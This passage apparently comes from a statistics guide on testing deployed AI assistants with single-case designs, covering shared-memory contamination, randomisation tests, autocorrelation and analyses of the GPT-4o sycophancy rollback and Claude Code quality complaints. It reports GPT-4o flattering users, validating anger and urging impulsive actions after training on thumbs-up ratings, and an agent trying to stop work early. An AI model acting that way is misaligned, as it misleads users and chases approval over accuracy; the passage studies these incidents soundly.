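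Forks can also show how an instruction works. After two weeks, the engineer takes the memory from each branch and tests it both with and without the instruction, on the same invoices. She might find these shares of missed mistakes:

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written without it | 24% | 15% |
| Notes written with it | 17% | 12% |

The instruction alone lowers the mistake rate by 9 points, and the notes alone lower it by 7. Together they lower it by 12 rather than 16, because they prevent some of the same mistakes. Both memories are two weeks older than the original, so maturation can't explain the difference between the rows. Tallam's experiments lacked the comparisons needed to separate these effects.

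Whichever design she chooses, the engineer should take measurements on copies of the agent. Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, found that their system had been retrieving answers from earlier runs of the same test. In one run, all 100 questions already had a stored answer. On one dataset, scores rose with each repetition in all six groups of repeated runs. Each probe also needs a fresh copy, or the agent may carry notes from one probe to the next.

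Freezing the memory for the whole study would also prevent maturation and carryover. But the engineer would then be studying an agent that can't learn, and would miss any effect that works through the notes. Wiping the memory before each condition causes a similar problem. When Son and colleagues did this, turning the memory on raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 4.6. Their questions were unrelated to one another, so a freshly wiped memory contained little of use. They conclude that their test could not show whether memory helps.

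If the agents' surroundings can't be copied and their memories can't safely be restored to an earlier state, the engineer can only stagger when each agent gets the instruction. The different baseline lengths matter more here than they did for the four shops' assistants, which had no memory. An improvement caused by accumulated notes should appear after a similar amount of use in every agent, while one caused by the instruction should appear soon after the instruction is given, however long the agent has been working. This design can't show what would happen if she later removed the instruction.

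### Two versions that share one memory

Each agent or branch also needs its own memory. Suppose the retailer tests a new instruction on half of its support assistant's customers. The instruction tells the assistant to look up warranty terms and save them for later. Looking them up reduces agreement with false claims by 4 points. The saved terms reduce it by up to 8 more points, in proportion to the share of conversations in which the assistant saves them.

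| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memories | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| One shared memory, half the customers each | 26% | 22% | 4 points |
| Everyone has the new version | – | 18% | – |

With a shared memory, both versions read the same saved terms, so the comparison leaves out the benefit of those terms. The retailer sees a 4-point improvement and may decide that the instruction isn't worth the extra time, although it would reduce the rate by 12 points if every customer had it. Carryover in an ABAB study is the same kind of contamination, except that it can pass only from earlier phases to later ones.

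*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a real case from a recommendation platform. The platform showed some users more recent content, and users in the control group began to consume more of it too, because the algorithms for both groups learned from the same data.

Li and colleagues also proved that sharing data can make the worse of two algorithms look better. Suppose one invoice agent takes time to ask suppliers about unfamiliar charges, and another never asks. On its own, the second agent would repeat the same mistakes for months. If the two share a memory, the second agent gets the answers without taking time to ask, so it looks better. If the retailer then uses only the second agent, no agent will ask suppliers about unfamiliar charges.

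*The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory* (tianpan.co) recommends storing each version's memories separately and logging which version wrote each memory the agent retrieves. If any retrieved memory came from the other version, the separation has failed. With separate memories, each version learns from only half the customers, so its memory fills up half as fast as in normal use. A four-week test therefore shows roughly how the agent would behave after two weeks.

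## Randomising the schedule and analysing the results

The engineer's study of the new help pages produced 24 percentages in four phases. Most single-case researchers would plot them and judge by eye whether the pages worked, but this judgment is less reliable than it looks. A randomisation test can supplement it only if the engineer chose the dates of her phase changes at random before the study began.

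### Reading the graph

Researchers usually look at six features:

| Feature | What to look for | The help-page study |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Different averages with and without the intervention | 29.25% with the old pages, 17.5% with the new |
| Trend | A rise or fall within a phase that may simply have continued into the next | No phase's trend line moves by more than 2 points |
| Variability | Scatter within phases that is small compared with the change | A standard deviation of about 2.3 points |
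| Overlap | Few sessions in one condition that reach the range of the other | None |
| Speed of change | A shift in the first session or two of a new phase | Each new phase starts at its new level |
| Consistency | Similar results in phases with the same condition | 29.5% and 29.0%; 18.0% and 17.0% |

All six features support the same conclusion here, but many graphs are harder to read. In *Machine learning to analyze single‐case graphs*, Lanovaz and Hranchuk (2021) gave 1,024 simulated A-B graphs to five behavior analysts who had doctorates and taught the subject, and asked them whether each graph showed a clear change. Because the graphs were simulated, the researchers knew that 640 contained a real effect and 384 did not.

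Pairs of experts agreed on only 75% of the graphs on average, with a range of 59% to 86%. The experts' accuracy ranged from 63% to 74%, whereas answering "yes" every time would have scored 62.5%. One expert saw a change in more than 40% of the graphs that had no effect, while the expert with the fewest false positives missed the most real effects.

Every expert reported more false positives when the researchers added a trend to the graphs. The researchers also raised all the values in half of the graphs by a larger constant, which is equivalent to changing the scale of the vertical axis. The size of the effect and the scatter stayed the same, but all five experts detected more effects on one scale than on the other. A 12-point drop, for example, looks modest on an axis from 0 to 100% and dramatic on one from 10 to 35%, so the engineer should choose her axis before she sees the data.

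A machine-learning model classified 81% of the same graphs correctly. It had an advantage because Lanovaz and Hranchuk had trained it on 96,000 graphs generated in the same way.

Real graphs may be easier to read. In Taylor and Lanovaz (2022), *Agreement between visual inspection and objective analysis methods*, five raters agreed on 84% of 198 phase comparisons from the treatment of six children with feeding problems (kappa 0.66). An earlier study that they replicated found 83% agreement among 52 experts on published graphs. But some of the clinical graphs were two flat lines at the same height, which are easy to agree on. The study also couldn't measure the raters' accuracy, because nobody knows which of the treatments worked.

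The experts in both studies also judged one phase change at a time, whereas an ABAB graph has three. Reading a graph by eye can also reveal what a single number hides, such as a second baseline that is still rising when the phase ends. Manolov, Losada and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Two-Phase Single-Case Data with Non-overlap and Mean Difference Indices*, recommend using visual and quantitative analysis together. This seems right for the engineer too, because she doesn't know how often she misreads a graph.

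### How a randomisation test works

Suppose the new pages had no effect at all. Each session would then have produced the same percentage whichever pages were up, and the schedule would be an arbitrary set of labels on 24 fixed numbers. A randomisation test shows how often arbitrary labels would produce a difference as large as the one the engineer observed. It has four steps:

1. Before the study, list every schedule that would be acceptable, and draw one at random.
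2. Run the study on that schedule, and subtract the average with the new pages from the average with the old ones.
3. Keep the 24 percentages in order, and recalculate the difference as if each of the other schedules had been the real one.
4. Count the schedules, including the real one, that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Their share of the list is the p-value.

The length of the list limits how small the p-value can be. Suppose the engineer accepts any ABAB schedule of 24 sessions with at least five in each phase. The four minimums use up 20 sessions, which leaves four spare sessions to divide among the phases. She can picture the spare sessions as four dots in a row, with three bars separating the phases. The pattern •|•|•|• gives every phase one extra session, and ••••||| gives all four to the first baseline. Each schedule corresponds to one choice of three positions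 for the bars out of seven, so there are

(7 × 6 × 5) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 35

schedules. The smallest possible p-value is 1/35, or about 0.029. For n sessions in I phases of at least k sessions each, Manolov and Tanious give the general formula

C(n − Ik + I − 1, I − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 30 sessions, the count rises to C(13, 3) = 286.

The engineer's actual schedule had six sessions in every phase, and the difference was 29.25 − 17.5 = 11.75 points. This is the largest difference among the 35 schedules. The next-largest, 11.35 points, comes from phases of 7, 5, 6 and 6 sessions, and the smallest, 5.70 points, comes from phases of 5, 5, 5 and 9. If she had drawn her schedule at random from the 35, the p-value would be 1/35, or about 0.029.

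With 35 schedules, the p-value is below 0.05 only if the real schedule ranks first, because second place gives 2/35, or 0.057. Six extra sessions raise the number of schedules to 286, and the real one can then rank as low as 14th, so the test tolerates much more noise.

The p-value is valid only if the schedule was drawn at random. If the engineer picked the dates herself, perhaps after a bad day or just before a release by the provider, the 35 possible schedules were not equally likely, and the same arithmetic would not give a valid p-value. With a random draw, the test doesn't require the sessions to be normally distributed or independent. Any cycles and updates that would have occurred regardless of the schedule are already part of the 24 numbers.

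A random schedule conflicts with two of her other rules, which are that every phase must last a whole number of weeks and at least two. Under these rules, an eight-week study has only one possible schedule, so no test is possible. An eleven-week study has C(6, 3) = 20 possible schedules and a smallest possible p-value of exactly 0.05, and a twelve-week study has 35 possible schedules.

She also wanted to wait until each phase was stable. For changing-criterion designs, Manolov and Tanious prefer to leave the baseline out of the random draw so that it can last as long as needed. The engineer can similarly wait for a stable baseline and only then draw the number of extra sessions in each phase. If an update later forces her to extend a phase, the schedule is no longer the one she drew, and the simplest remedy is to start again with a new draw.

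### Random order in staggered designs

In a multiple-baseline design, the experimenter can fix the starting dates and randomise the order in which the tiers start. Three tiers have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or 0.17. Four tiers have 24 orders, which lowers the minimum to 0.042. Three tiers can therefore meet the usual standard of three demonstrations but are too few for this test to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

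Suppose the engineer drew at random the order in which the four shops moved to the new search tool. A suitable statistic is the drop in each shop's weekly average from the week before its move to the week of its move, averaged over the four shops. The drops were 9, 10, 10 and 11 points, so the average is 10. The largest average among the other 23 possible orders is 6.25, which comes from swapping the kitchen and toy shops. The actual order therefore gives the largest average of all 24, and the p-value is 1/24. The provider's update in week 6 doesn't distort the 10-point estimate, because none of the shops moved that week.

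An experimenter with only three tiers can randomise the starting dates as well as the order of the tiers. Bouwmeester and Jongerling (2020) studied a procedure of this kind in *Power of a randomization test*, in which each position in the order has its own range of possible dates. If each range contains two dates, three tiers have 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 possible schedules, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/48, or about 0.021.

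They also simulated the test's power, the chance that it detects a real effect. With six tiers, 60 measurements in each and an effect of one standard deviation, the power was 97%. It fell to 40% when the effect took the first quarter of the intervention phase to develop, and to 15% when it took half the phase. An instruction that works mainly through an agent's accumulating notes could easily be this slow. For a single A-B series with a random starting date, they describe the power as close to zero unless the effect exceeds 1.5 standard deviations and there are more than 40 measurements.

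### Alternating quickly between conditions

An alternating-treatments design can switch conditions every session. As *A Randomized Case Series Approach to Testing Efficacy of Interventions* explains, the order can be completely random, as in ABBABABBBBAABA, whereas a phase design has to keep the sessions of each phase together. A common compromise is to group the sessions in pairs and toss a coin to decide which condition comes first in each pair. Eight pairs have 2⁸ = 256 possible schedules, so 16 sessions can give a p-value as small as 0.004.

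Suppose the engineer changes the help pages overnight and runs one session a day for 16 days. After the fourth pair, the provider installs an update that lowers every result by about 6 points. These are the percentages of false claims that the assistant agreed with:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pages | 31.0 | 27.5 | 30.0 | 32.5 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 19.5 | 24.0 | 26.5 |
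| New pages | 19.5 | 17.0 | 20.5 | 18.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Difference | 11.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 14.0 | 11.5 |

A different schedule would swap the labels in some pairs, reversing the sign of their differences. All eight observed differences are positive, so any reversal lowers the average, and the p-value is 1/256. The update made the two sets of results overlap, with one session with the old pages scoring 19.5% and one with the new pages scoring 20.5%. But it lowered both scores in each later pair, so it canceled out of the differences.

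If the update had fallen between the two sessions of one pair, it would have changed that pair's difference by 6 points, but the average across the eight pairs by only 0.75 points. In an A-B study, an update on the day of the phase change would have distorted the result by all 6 points.

Fast alternation handles slow drift equally well. The baseline drift of half a point a day would make two-week phases differ by 7 points, but it changes the difference within a daily pair by only half a point, in a direction that depends on the coin flip. Averaged over eight pairs, this adds an error of about 0.5/√8, or 0.2 points.

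Carryover, however, can hide most of the effect in this design. Suppose the true rates are 30% and 18%, but on the first day after each change, half of the assistant's searches still return stored copies of the previous pages. Any session that follows a change then averages 24%. The second session of every pair follows a change, and so does the first session about half the time, so about three-quarters of all sessions are affected. The expected averages are about 25.5% and 22.5%, a difference of 3 points instead of 12. In an ABAB study with six daily sessions per phase, the same fault affects only three of the 24 sessions, and the engineer would still see a 10.5-point effect.

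Technology firms run a similar design, the switchback experiment, on whole cities or marketplaces. A fair coin decides the condition at each switching point, so the same condition may come up several times in a row. Bojinov and colleagues worked out how often to toss the coin when the effect of a condition persists for m periods after it ends. Their analysis counts a period only if the condition has stayed the same through that period and the m before it. More frequent tosses therefore give more independent assignments to compare but fewer periods that count.

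They found that the best compromise is to toss the coin about once every m periods, with the first and last stretches twice as long. If the effect of a pricing rule takes two hours to fade, the platform should toss the coin every two hours, whether it records results every hour or every half hour. If the assistant's stored copies last two days, the engineer would toss the coin on days 1, 5, 7 and 9 of a 12-day study. Four tosses allow only 16 schedules, too few for a p-value below 0.05, so the study would need to be longer.

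### When one session predicts the next

Autocorrelation is the correlation between successive measurements in a series. If xₜ is the result of session t and x̄ is the average of a phase, the usual estimate is

r = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊₁ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)².

When the correlation between consecutive results, r, is positive, high results tend to follow high results, and each new session adds less information. If each result depends on earlier ones only through the one just before it, n sessions give roughly as much information as n(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. Twelve sessions are equivalent to about eight independent ones when r is 0.2, the average that Lanovaz and Hranchuk cite for single-case graphs, and about four when r is 0.5. An ordinary t-test assumes that sessions are independent, so it produces too many false positives.

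People's moods and habits last from one day to the next, but a model that starts every conversation afresh carries nothing over. If its underlying rates stay the same, the random variation in Monday's answers is independent of that in Tuesday's, so r should be close to zero.

The best evidence for this comes from *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026). Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests to a rented model five times a day on two days. Each request asked the model to rank ten solutions to a problem. Two runs from the same day typically gave identical rankings for 80.5% of the requests, and two runs from different days for 80.0%. If the model had been in a different state each day, same-day runs would have agreed noticeably more often than runs from different days.

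Zhu and Zhang checked this with a test much like the engineer's. The ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways, and 98% of these divisions gave a difference at least as large as the one between the actual days. A repetition over five days gave nearly the same result, and so did models from four providers. However, the runs on one of the five days agreed with each other less than the runs on the other days did.

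Two other studies are less informative. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task over five days, including a weekend, and found relatively stable averages. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested more than a dozen models repeatedly over two weeks in August 2026. No model's scores rose or fell consistently, but they fluctuated enough to change the rankings. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that models may improve and degrade after release. Sampling noise is a simpler explanation for much of the fluctuation. With about 100 questions, it could move a score by up to 4 or 5 points, and the top two models were only 1 point apart.

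Even a model without memory can produce autocorrelated results if something around it changes slowly. Examples are a gradual rollout, a grader that becomes more lenient, and the daily and weekly cycles that Tschisgale and Wulff reported. An update in the middle of a phase also produces autocorrelation, because sessions before the update resemble one another, as do sessions after it.

Server load could have a similar effect, because it changes how the model's calculations are rounded. When Zhu and Zhang ran a model on their own server, heavy traffic made repeated rankings disagree 8.4 times as often. Heavy traffic therefore makes answers more variable, but it would shift their average only if the rounding errors favoured one kind of answer.

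In the help-page study, r is about −0.6 within phases, so high and low sessions tended to alternate. Short phases push this estimate below zero even when sessions are independent, but by only about 0.2 here. The engineer should look for a cause, such as requests that alternate between two differently configured servers. The pattern doesn't weaken her conclusion, because alternation makes a phase average more stable.

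### Power and false positives

Autocorrelation doesn't invalidate a randomisation test, but it can make real effects harder to detect. Manolov and Tanious summarize earlier simulations of ABAB studies with 20 measurements and at least three in each phase. Power was about 60% for an effect of 1.4 standard deviations and 80% for an effect of 2 standard deviations, and positive autocorrelation lowered it. In Bouwmeester and Jongerling's six-tier example, an autocorrelation of 0.5 reduced power from 97% to 80%.

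Simulations of randomized pairs gave the opposite result, with more power when autocorrelation was positive. This makes sense because neighboring sessions then share the same temporary highs and lows, which cancel when the analyst subtracts one session's score from the other's. Six pairs were enough for 80% power at an effect of 2 standard deviations, but even twelve pairs were too few at 1 standard deviation.

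In their simulations of changing-criterion designs, Manolov and Tanious found false-positive rates below 5% in most conditions. The exceptions were some schedules whose middle phases were longer than the first and last. These exceptions are consistent with the test's guarantee, which covers the average false-positive rate over all the schedules the experimenter could have drawn. Each simulation used one fixed schedule, and a single schedule can have a higher rate than the average. An experimenter who always picks the same convenient schedule therefore loses the guarantee.

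### The size of the effect

A p-value doesn't show how much the pages helped. The clearest measure is the mean difference,

D = Ā − B̄,

where Ā and B̄ are the averages with the old and new pages. Here it is 11.75 percentage points, a reduction of about 40% in wrong answers. If the sessions are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 2 points.

Many single-case studies also report the nonoverlap of all pairs, the statistic behind the What Works Clearinghouse's checks on baselines, here applied to sessions with and without the intervention. When lower results are better, the formula is

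NAP = [number of pairs with a > b + ½ × number of pairs with a = b] / (n_A × n_B),

where a is a result without the intervention, b is a result with it, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of sessions. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen session with the new pages is better than a randomly chosen session with the old ones. A value of 0.5 means no difference. In the help-page study, the new pages did better in all 144 pairs, so NAP is 1.

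NAP reaches its maximum of 1 once the two sets of results stop overlapping, so it would still be 1 if the new pages had cut agreement to 5%. Manolov and colleagues also warn against using it when the results were already improving. In an A-B study where agreement falls by one point every session and the pages have no effect, every later session is better than every earlier one, so NAP is again 1.

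For a deployed model, NAP also depends on the number of prompts per session. Suppose the true rates are 30% and 18% and sampling is the only source of noise. With 20 prompts per session, NAP would be about 0.82. With 200 prompts, it would be almost 1, although the effect is the same. The same problem affects any measure that divides the difference by the standard deviation between sessions. The engineer should therefore report the difference in percentage points first, along with the number of prompts.

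### Why more prompts do not replace phase changes

A large probe set can't make up for a short study. The first two phases of the help-page study contain 1,200 answers each, and an ordinary test that treats every answer as independent puts the 11.5-point difference between them at 6.7 standard errors. The test would give the same result if the pages did nothing and the difference came from a better model that the provider installed the same morning. Extra answers make the engineer more certain that the rate changed, but they don't help her identify the cause.

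They don't improve the randomisation test's smallest p-value either. The list has 35 schedules whether each session has 200 prompts or 20,000.

A simple model shows how much each kind of effort helps. Suppose outside events shift the assistant's rate from phase to phase with a standard deviation of ω, and from day to day within a phase with a standard deviation of τ. With k phases per condition, s sessions per phase and m prompts per session, the standard error of the mean difference is

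√{ (2/k) × [ω² + (τ² + σ²/m)/s] },

where σ² is the variance of a single answer. The number of prompts affects only the last term. With ω and τ both at 2 points, six sessions per phase and a 30% chance of agreement, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Design | 200 prompts | 2,000 prompts | 20,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| ABAB | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| ABABABAB | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

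Sending a hundred times as many prompts in an A-B study reduces the standard error from 3.6 to 3.1 points. Adding two phases with the original 200 prompts reduces it to 2.5 with only twice as many prompts in total. If the engineer can afford more than a few hundred prompts per session, she should spend the money on more phases instead.

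## Judging rollbacks that were not planned as experiments

So far the engineer has controlled the timing of every change. She will also see claims that a provider's model got worse one month and recovered the next, usually based on events that nobody planned as an experiment. The provider ships an update, users complain, the provider removes the update, and the complaints fade. This sequence resembles an ABA withdrawal design, but in most cases nobody was measuring the behavior before the update.

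To judge such a claim, she needs to know what changed, when, and for which users. She also needs to know what was measured throughout and what else happened at the time. Two episodes have unusually good records.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's dates give these phases:

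| Dates | Model | System prompt | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 24 | Earlier version | Original | A |
| April 24–25 | A mixture, during the rollout | Original | Transition |
| April 25–27 | Updated version | Original | B |
| Late April 27 to April 28 | Updated version | Patched | B with a patch |
| April 28–29 | A mixture, during the rollback | Uncertain | Transition |
| After the rollback | Earlier version | Uncertain | Second A, if OpenAI had removed the patch |

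The updated model ran for all users with its original prompt only from Friday to late Sunday. Comparing that period with the previous few days would therefore mean comparing a weekend with weekdays, when people may ask for different things.

The patch causes a bigger problem. Suppose the same test prompts had been sent throughout, and the share of answers endorsing a bad plan was 10% before the update, 30% after it, 18% with the patch and 8% after the rollback. The patch had already removed 12 of the 22 points between 30% and 8%, so the rollback would not account for the whole drop. If the patch stayed in place, the last phase combined the old model with a new system prompt, which could explain why the rate ended below its original level. If OpenAI removed the patch during the rollback, the model and the system prompt changed at the same time, so their effects could not be separated.

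Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, calls the prompt patch a temporary fix, which suggests that OpenAI removed it, but OpenAI does not say when. OpenAI could still separate the effect of the patch from that of the rollback by running both versions of the model with both prompts, side by side. An outsider could not do this after the rollback.

Those percentages are invented because OpenAI published no such series. None of its pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. The claim that the update made the model worse is still credible, since OpenAI knew what it had changed and was admitting a mistake. But we can't tell from its account how much worse the model became or how completely it recovered.

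### Why the A/B tests looked good

OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before launch, and the results favored it. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. It failed because these measures reflect what users like, and people often like answers that agree with them.

In an invented example, 50 of every 1,000 conversations involve a bad plan. The old version endorses 5 of these plans and corrects 45, while the new version endorses 20 and corrects 30. Users give a thumbs-up to 90% of endorsements but only 50% of corrections. The old version gets 5 × 0.9 + 45 × 0.5 = 27 thumbs-up, and the new one gets 20 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.5 = 33. The new version therefore scores higher on the test even though it endorses four times as many bad plans.

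Testing the update on more users would have given the same wrong answer more precisely. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, so the test partly measured whether the model had learned to get the kind of approval it was trained to get. OpenAI thinks these ratings weakened the influence of another signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because the users in the test liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' impressions were weak evidence about causes, but they concerned the relevant behavior. OpenAI also reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. Testing the changes separately could not show their combined effect.

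### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which reads and edits a user's files. In the spring of 2026, many users complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. On March 26, it introduced a bug while trying to make old sessions cheaper to resume. The software was supposed to delete earlier reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so the agent had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final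 answers to 100.

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Memory-clearing bug | Brevity instruction | New model available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Yes | | | |
| March 26–April 6 | Yes | Yes | | |
| April 7–9 | | Yes | | |
| April 10–15 | | | | |
| April 16–19 | | | Yes | Opus 4.7 |
| From April 20 | | | | Opus 4.7 |

Even this table omits differences between users. The new default did not affect users who had set the effort level themselves, and users who never left a session idle for an hour did not trigger the bug. A user in both groups would have noticed nothing until April 16. An average over all users mixes these histories, and Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

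The same differences could help an investigator who had recorded the model's results on identical tasks. Only the effort change would affect fresh sessions at the default setting, so they should improve on April 7. Sessions resumed after a long break should improve again on April 10, while fresh ones should not change. If both kinds improved on April 10, the bug alone would not explain the improvement.

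The brevity instruction is harder to assess because it was introduced with a new model. Users who switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 on April 16 got new weights and a new prompt together. Those who stayed with Opus 4.6 got only the new prompt, but that prompt also contained other changes. The instruction's removal on April 20 gives a better comparison because Opus 4.7 was in use before and after it. However, the instruction had been in place for only four days, including a weekend.

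It also helps to check whether a rollback took place as announced. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a user who found verbosity instructions still in the system prompt after April 20. The user quoted the words "short and concise", which do not appear in Anthropic's published instruction, so the prompt may have contained another request for brevity. The user also wrote a script to counter five faults. InfoQ cites the script's success as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but this evidence is weak because the script did much more than cancel a word limit and the user describes no comparison without it.

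### The API as a partial comparison

Anthropic says that none of this affected its API, which developers use to call the same models from their own programs. API requests can therefore serve as something like an untreated tier. If someone had sent the same coding tasks through both Claude Code and the API every day, and only Claude Code's results had worsened, new weights or a fault in the shared serving software would have been unlikely causes.

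The comparison would still not show which part of Claude Code was responsible, because the product adds its own system prompt, tools, effort setting and handling of past reasoning, all of which an ordinary API request lacks. API customers also do different work, so comparing user satisfaction between the two groups would be much less informative than sending identical tasks to Claude Code and the API. Anthropic reports that the API was unaffected but publishes no series of results to show it.

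A developer could have run a better test through the API by sending the same task at high and medium effort on the same day, since Claude Code passes its effort setting to the API with each request. This side-by-side experiment on the March 4 change would still be possible after Anthropic reversed the change, as long as the model remained available.

### Removing one line at a time

Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind on the brevity instruction. It removed single lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each removal, a procedure called ablation. On one evaluation, the instruction lowered results by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had found no loss in several weeks of tests before the launch, which used a narrower set of evaluations.

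This is the best causal evidence in the episode, because the model and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. Both models did worse with the line than without it, which also rules out the simultaneous model release as the explanation for the difference.

The 3% figure comes from one evaluation in a larger set, and Anthropic gives neither the size of the set nor a margin of error. If the instruction had no effect, the chance that at least one of 20 independent evaluations would show a drop at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance that at least one would show a drop for both models is only 1 − (1 − 0.05²)²⁰, or about 5%, if the two models' errors are independent. The second model therefore adds considerable evidence that the instruction had an effect, though repeating the test on new tasks would add more.

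The result also explains only a small part of the complaints, because users had been complaining since early March and the instruction did not exist until April 16. For the other two causes, the bug and the lower effort, Anthropic does not report how much either reduced the quality of the work. Engineers did find the bug in the code and could say exactly what it did, which makes it a very plausible cause of forgetfulness.

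### What the user audit measured

The most detailed outside evidence is *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), an audit of 6,852 session files from January 30 to April 1. InfoQ credits the published audit to Stella Laurenzo, while benvanik presents this copy as Claude's analysis of benvanik's own logs. Its main measure, the number of files the agent read per edit, fell from 6.6 in the period the audit calls good to 2.0 in late March. The share of edits to files the agent had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%.

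The weekly figures are more useful than these averages:

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Known changes |
|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Opus 4.6, with adaptive thinking |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Lower default effort; reasoning starts to disappear from the logs |
| March 9 | 2.2 | Reasoning fully hidden |
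| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Memory-clearing bug |
| March 30 | 1.6 | |

Most of the decline came before March 4, so the lower default effort cannot have caused it. The audit instead emphasizes the hiding of the model's reasoning, which appeared in more and more of the logs between March 5 and March 12. But Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display. The audit also estimates that the amount of reasoning had already fallen by about two-thirds in late February.

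Cherny pointed to two other changes, the lower effort setting and adaptive thinking, which arrived with Opus 4.6 on February 9 and lets the model decide how long to reason. He later examined five transcripts in which every request had used high effort. The turns with invented details contained no reasoning, while those with deep reasoning were correct. This suggests that adaptive thinking was a fourth cause, missing from Anthropic's list of three, and it fits the timing of the audit's decline better than any of them. Cherny suggested switching it off. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but another kept getting poor results.

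The audit has other problems, which are common in records that people put together after they have become unhappy:

- The baseline is thin. The January logs were lost, and the percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the good period, against about 15,000 in the period from March 8 to March 23.
- The workload changed. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March the number rose to between five and ten or more, across ten projects. Requests rose from about 1,500 in February to 119,000 in March. Different projects may need different amounts of reading.
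- One measure probably did not exist during the baseline. A script that caught the agent trying to stop early fired 173 times after March 8 and never before. The audit says that the script had been unnecessary earlier, so the zero may only mean that nobody had written it. Searching the February transcripts for the same phrases would have settled this.
- The audit divides its periods at March 8, the day on which users reported the decline, and not at the date of a known change.

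Some of the audit's measures do not have the missing-script problem. For example, the user interrupted the agent 0.9 times per thousand tool calls in the good period and 5.9 times after March 8. Something probably changed in how this agent worked for this user, but the audit can't establish the cause.

InfoQ writes that the audit's symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes, which seems to overstate the match. The audit's data end on April 1, before the brevity instruction existed and before Anthropic had reversed either of the other two changes. Any evidence that Claude Code improved after the rollbacks must therefore come from other data.

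### Fitting an interrupted time series

When an outsider does have a long series and a known date of change, the usual analysis is an interrupted time series. It fits one straight line before the change and another after it:

yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃(t − T)Dₜ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the result at time t, and T is the date of the change. Dₜ is 0 before T and 1 from T onward. β₀ is the starting level and β₁ is the slope before the change. β₂ is the sudden change in level at T, β₃ is the change in slope, and εₜ is the remaining noise. To include a rollback at time R, the analyst adds two more terms of the same form with R in place of T. If the slope never changes and the recovery is complete, the second change in level should be about −β₂.

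The equation improves on a comparison of averages because it allows for a trend that was already under way. But β₂ and β₃ measure the effect of the change only under the strong assumptions that the old line would have continued without the change, that nothing else that matters changed at T, that the measure and the mix of tasks stayed the same throughout, and that the analyst took T from a record of changes rather than from a bend in the graph. The analyst also has to correct the usual margins of error for autocorrelation.

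The estimated effect of a change can depend heavily on these assumptions, as the audit's weekly figures show. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the effect of the March 4 reduction in default effort. She excludes the incomplete first week and the week of the change, leaving four weeks on each side. Reads per edit average 4.4 before the change and 1.9 after, a drop of 2.5.

The equation gives nearly the opposite result. The first line falls by 1.17 reads per edit each week, so it predicts only 0.3 for the week of March 9. The second line begins at 2.1, which makes β₂ about +1.8. Taken literally, this would mean that lowering the effort made the agent read more. But the first line also predicts −3.2 reads per edit for March 30, which is impossible, so a straight line is the wrong shape. Fitting the line to the logarithms of the ratios avoids negative values, but it still predicts 1.6 for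 the week of March 9, below the actual 2.2.

Another analyst could object that the release of Opus 4.6 brought new weights, so the earliest weeks belong to a different case. Dropping them leaves only two complete weeks before the March change, with an average of 3.0, and reduces the drop to 1.1. Analysts can't tell from two points whether a decline was still under way. The estimated effect ranges from a loss of 2.5 to a gain of 1.8, depending on choices that analysts can't settle with these data. A daily probe set, with monitoring for version updates, would have been far more useful than these thousands of session files.

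Adding a term for each of the three changes to Claude Code would not solve the problem either. The periods in the overlap table could in principle be used to estimate three separate effects, but one period lasted only three days, and the estimates would depend on the assumption that the effects simply add together.

### Complaints measure users too

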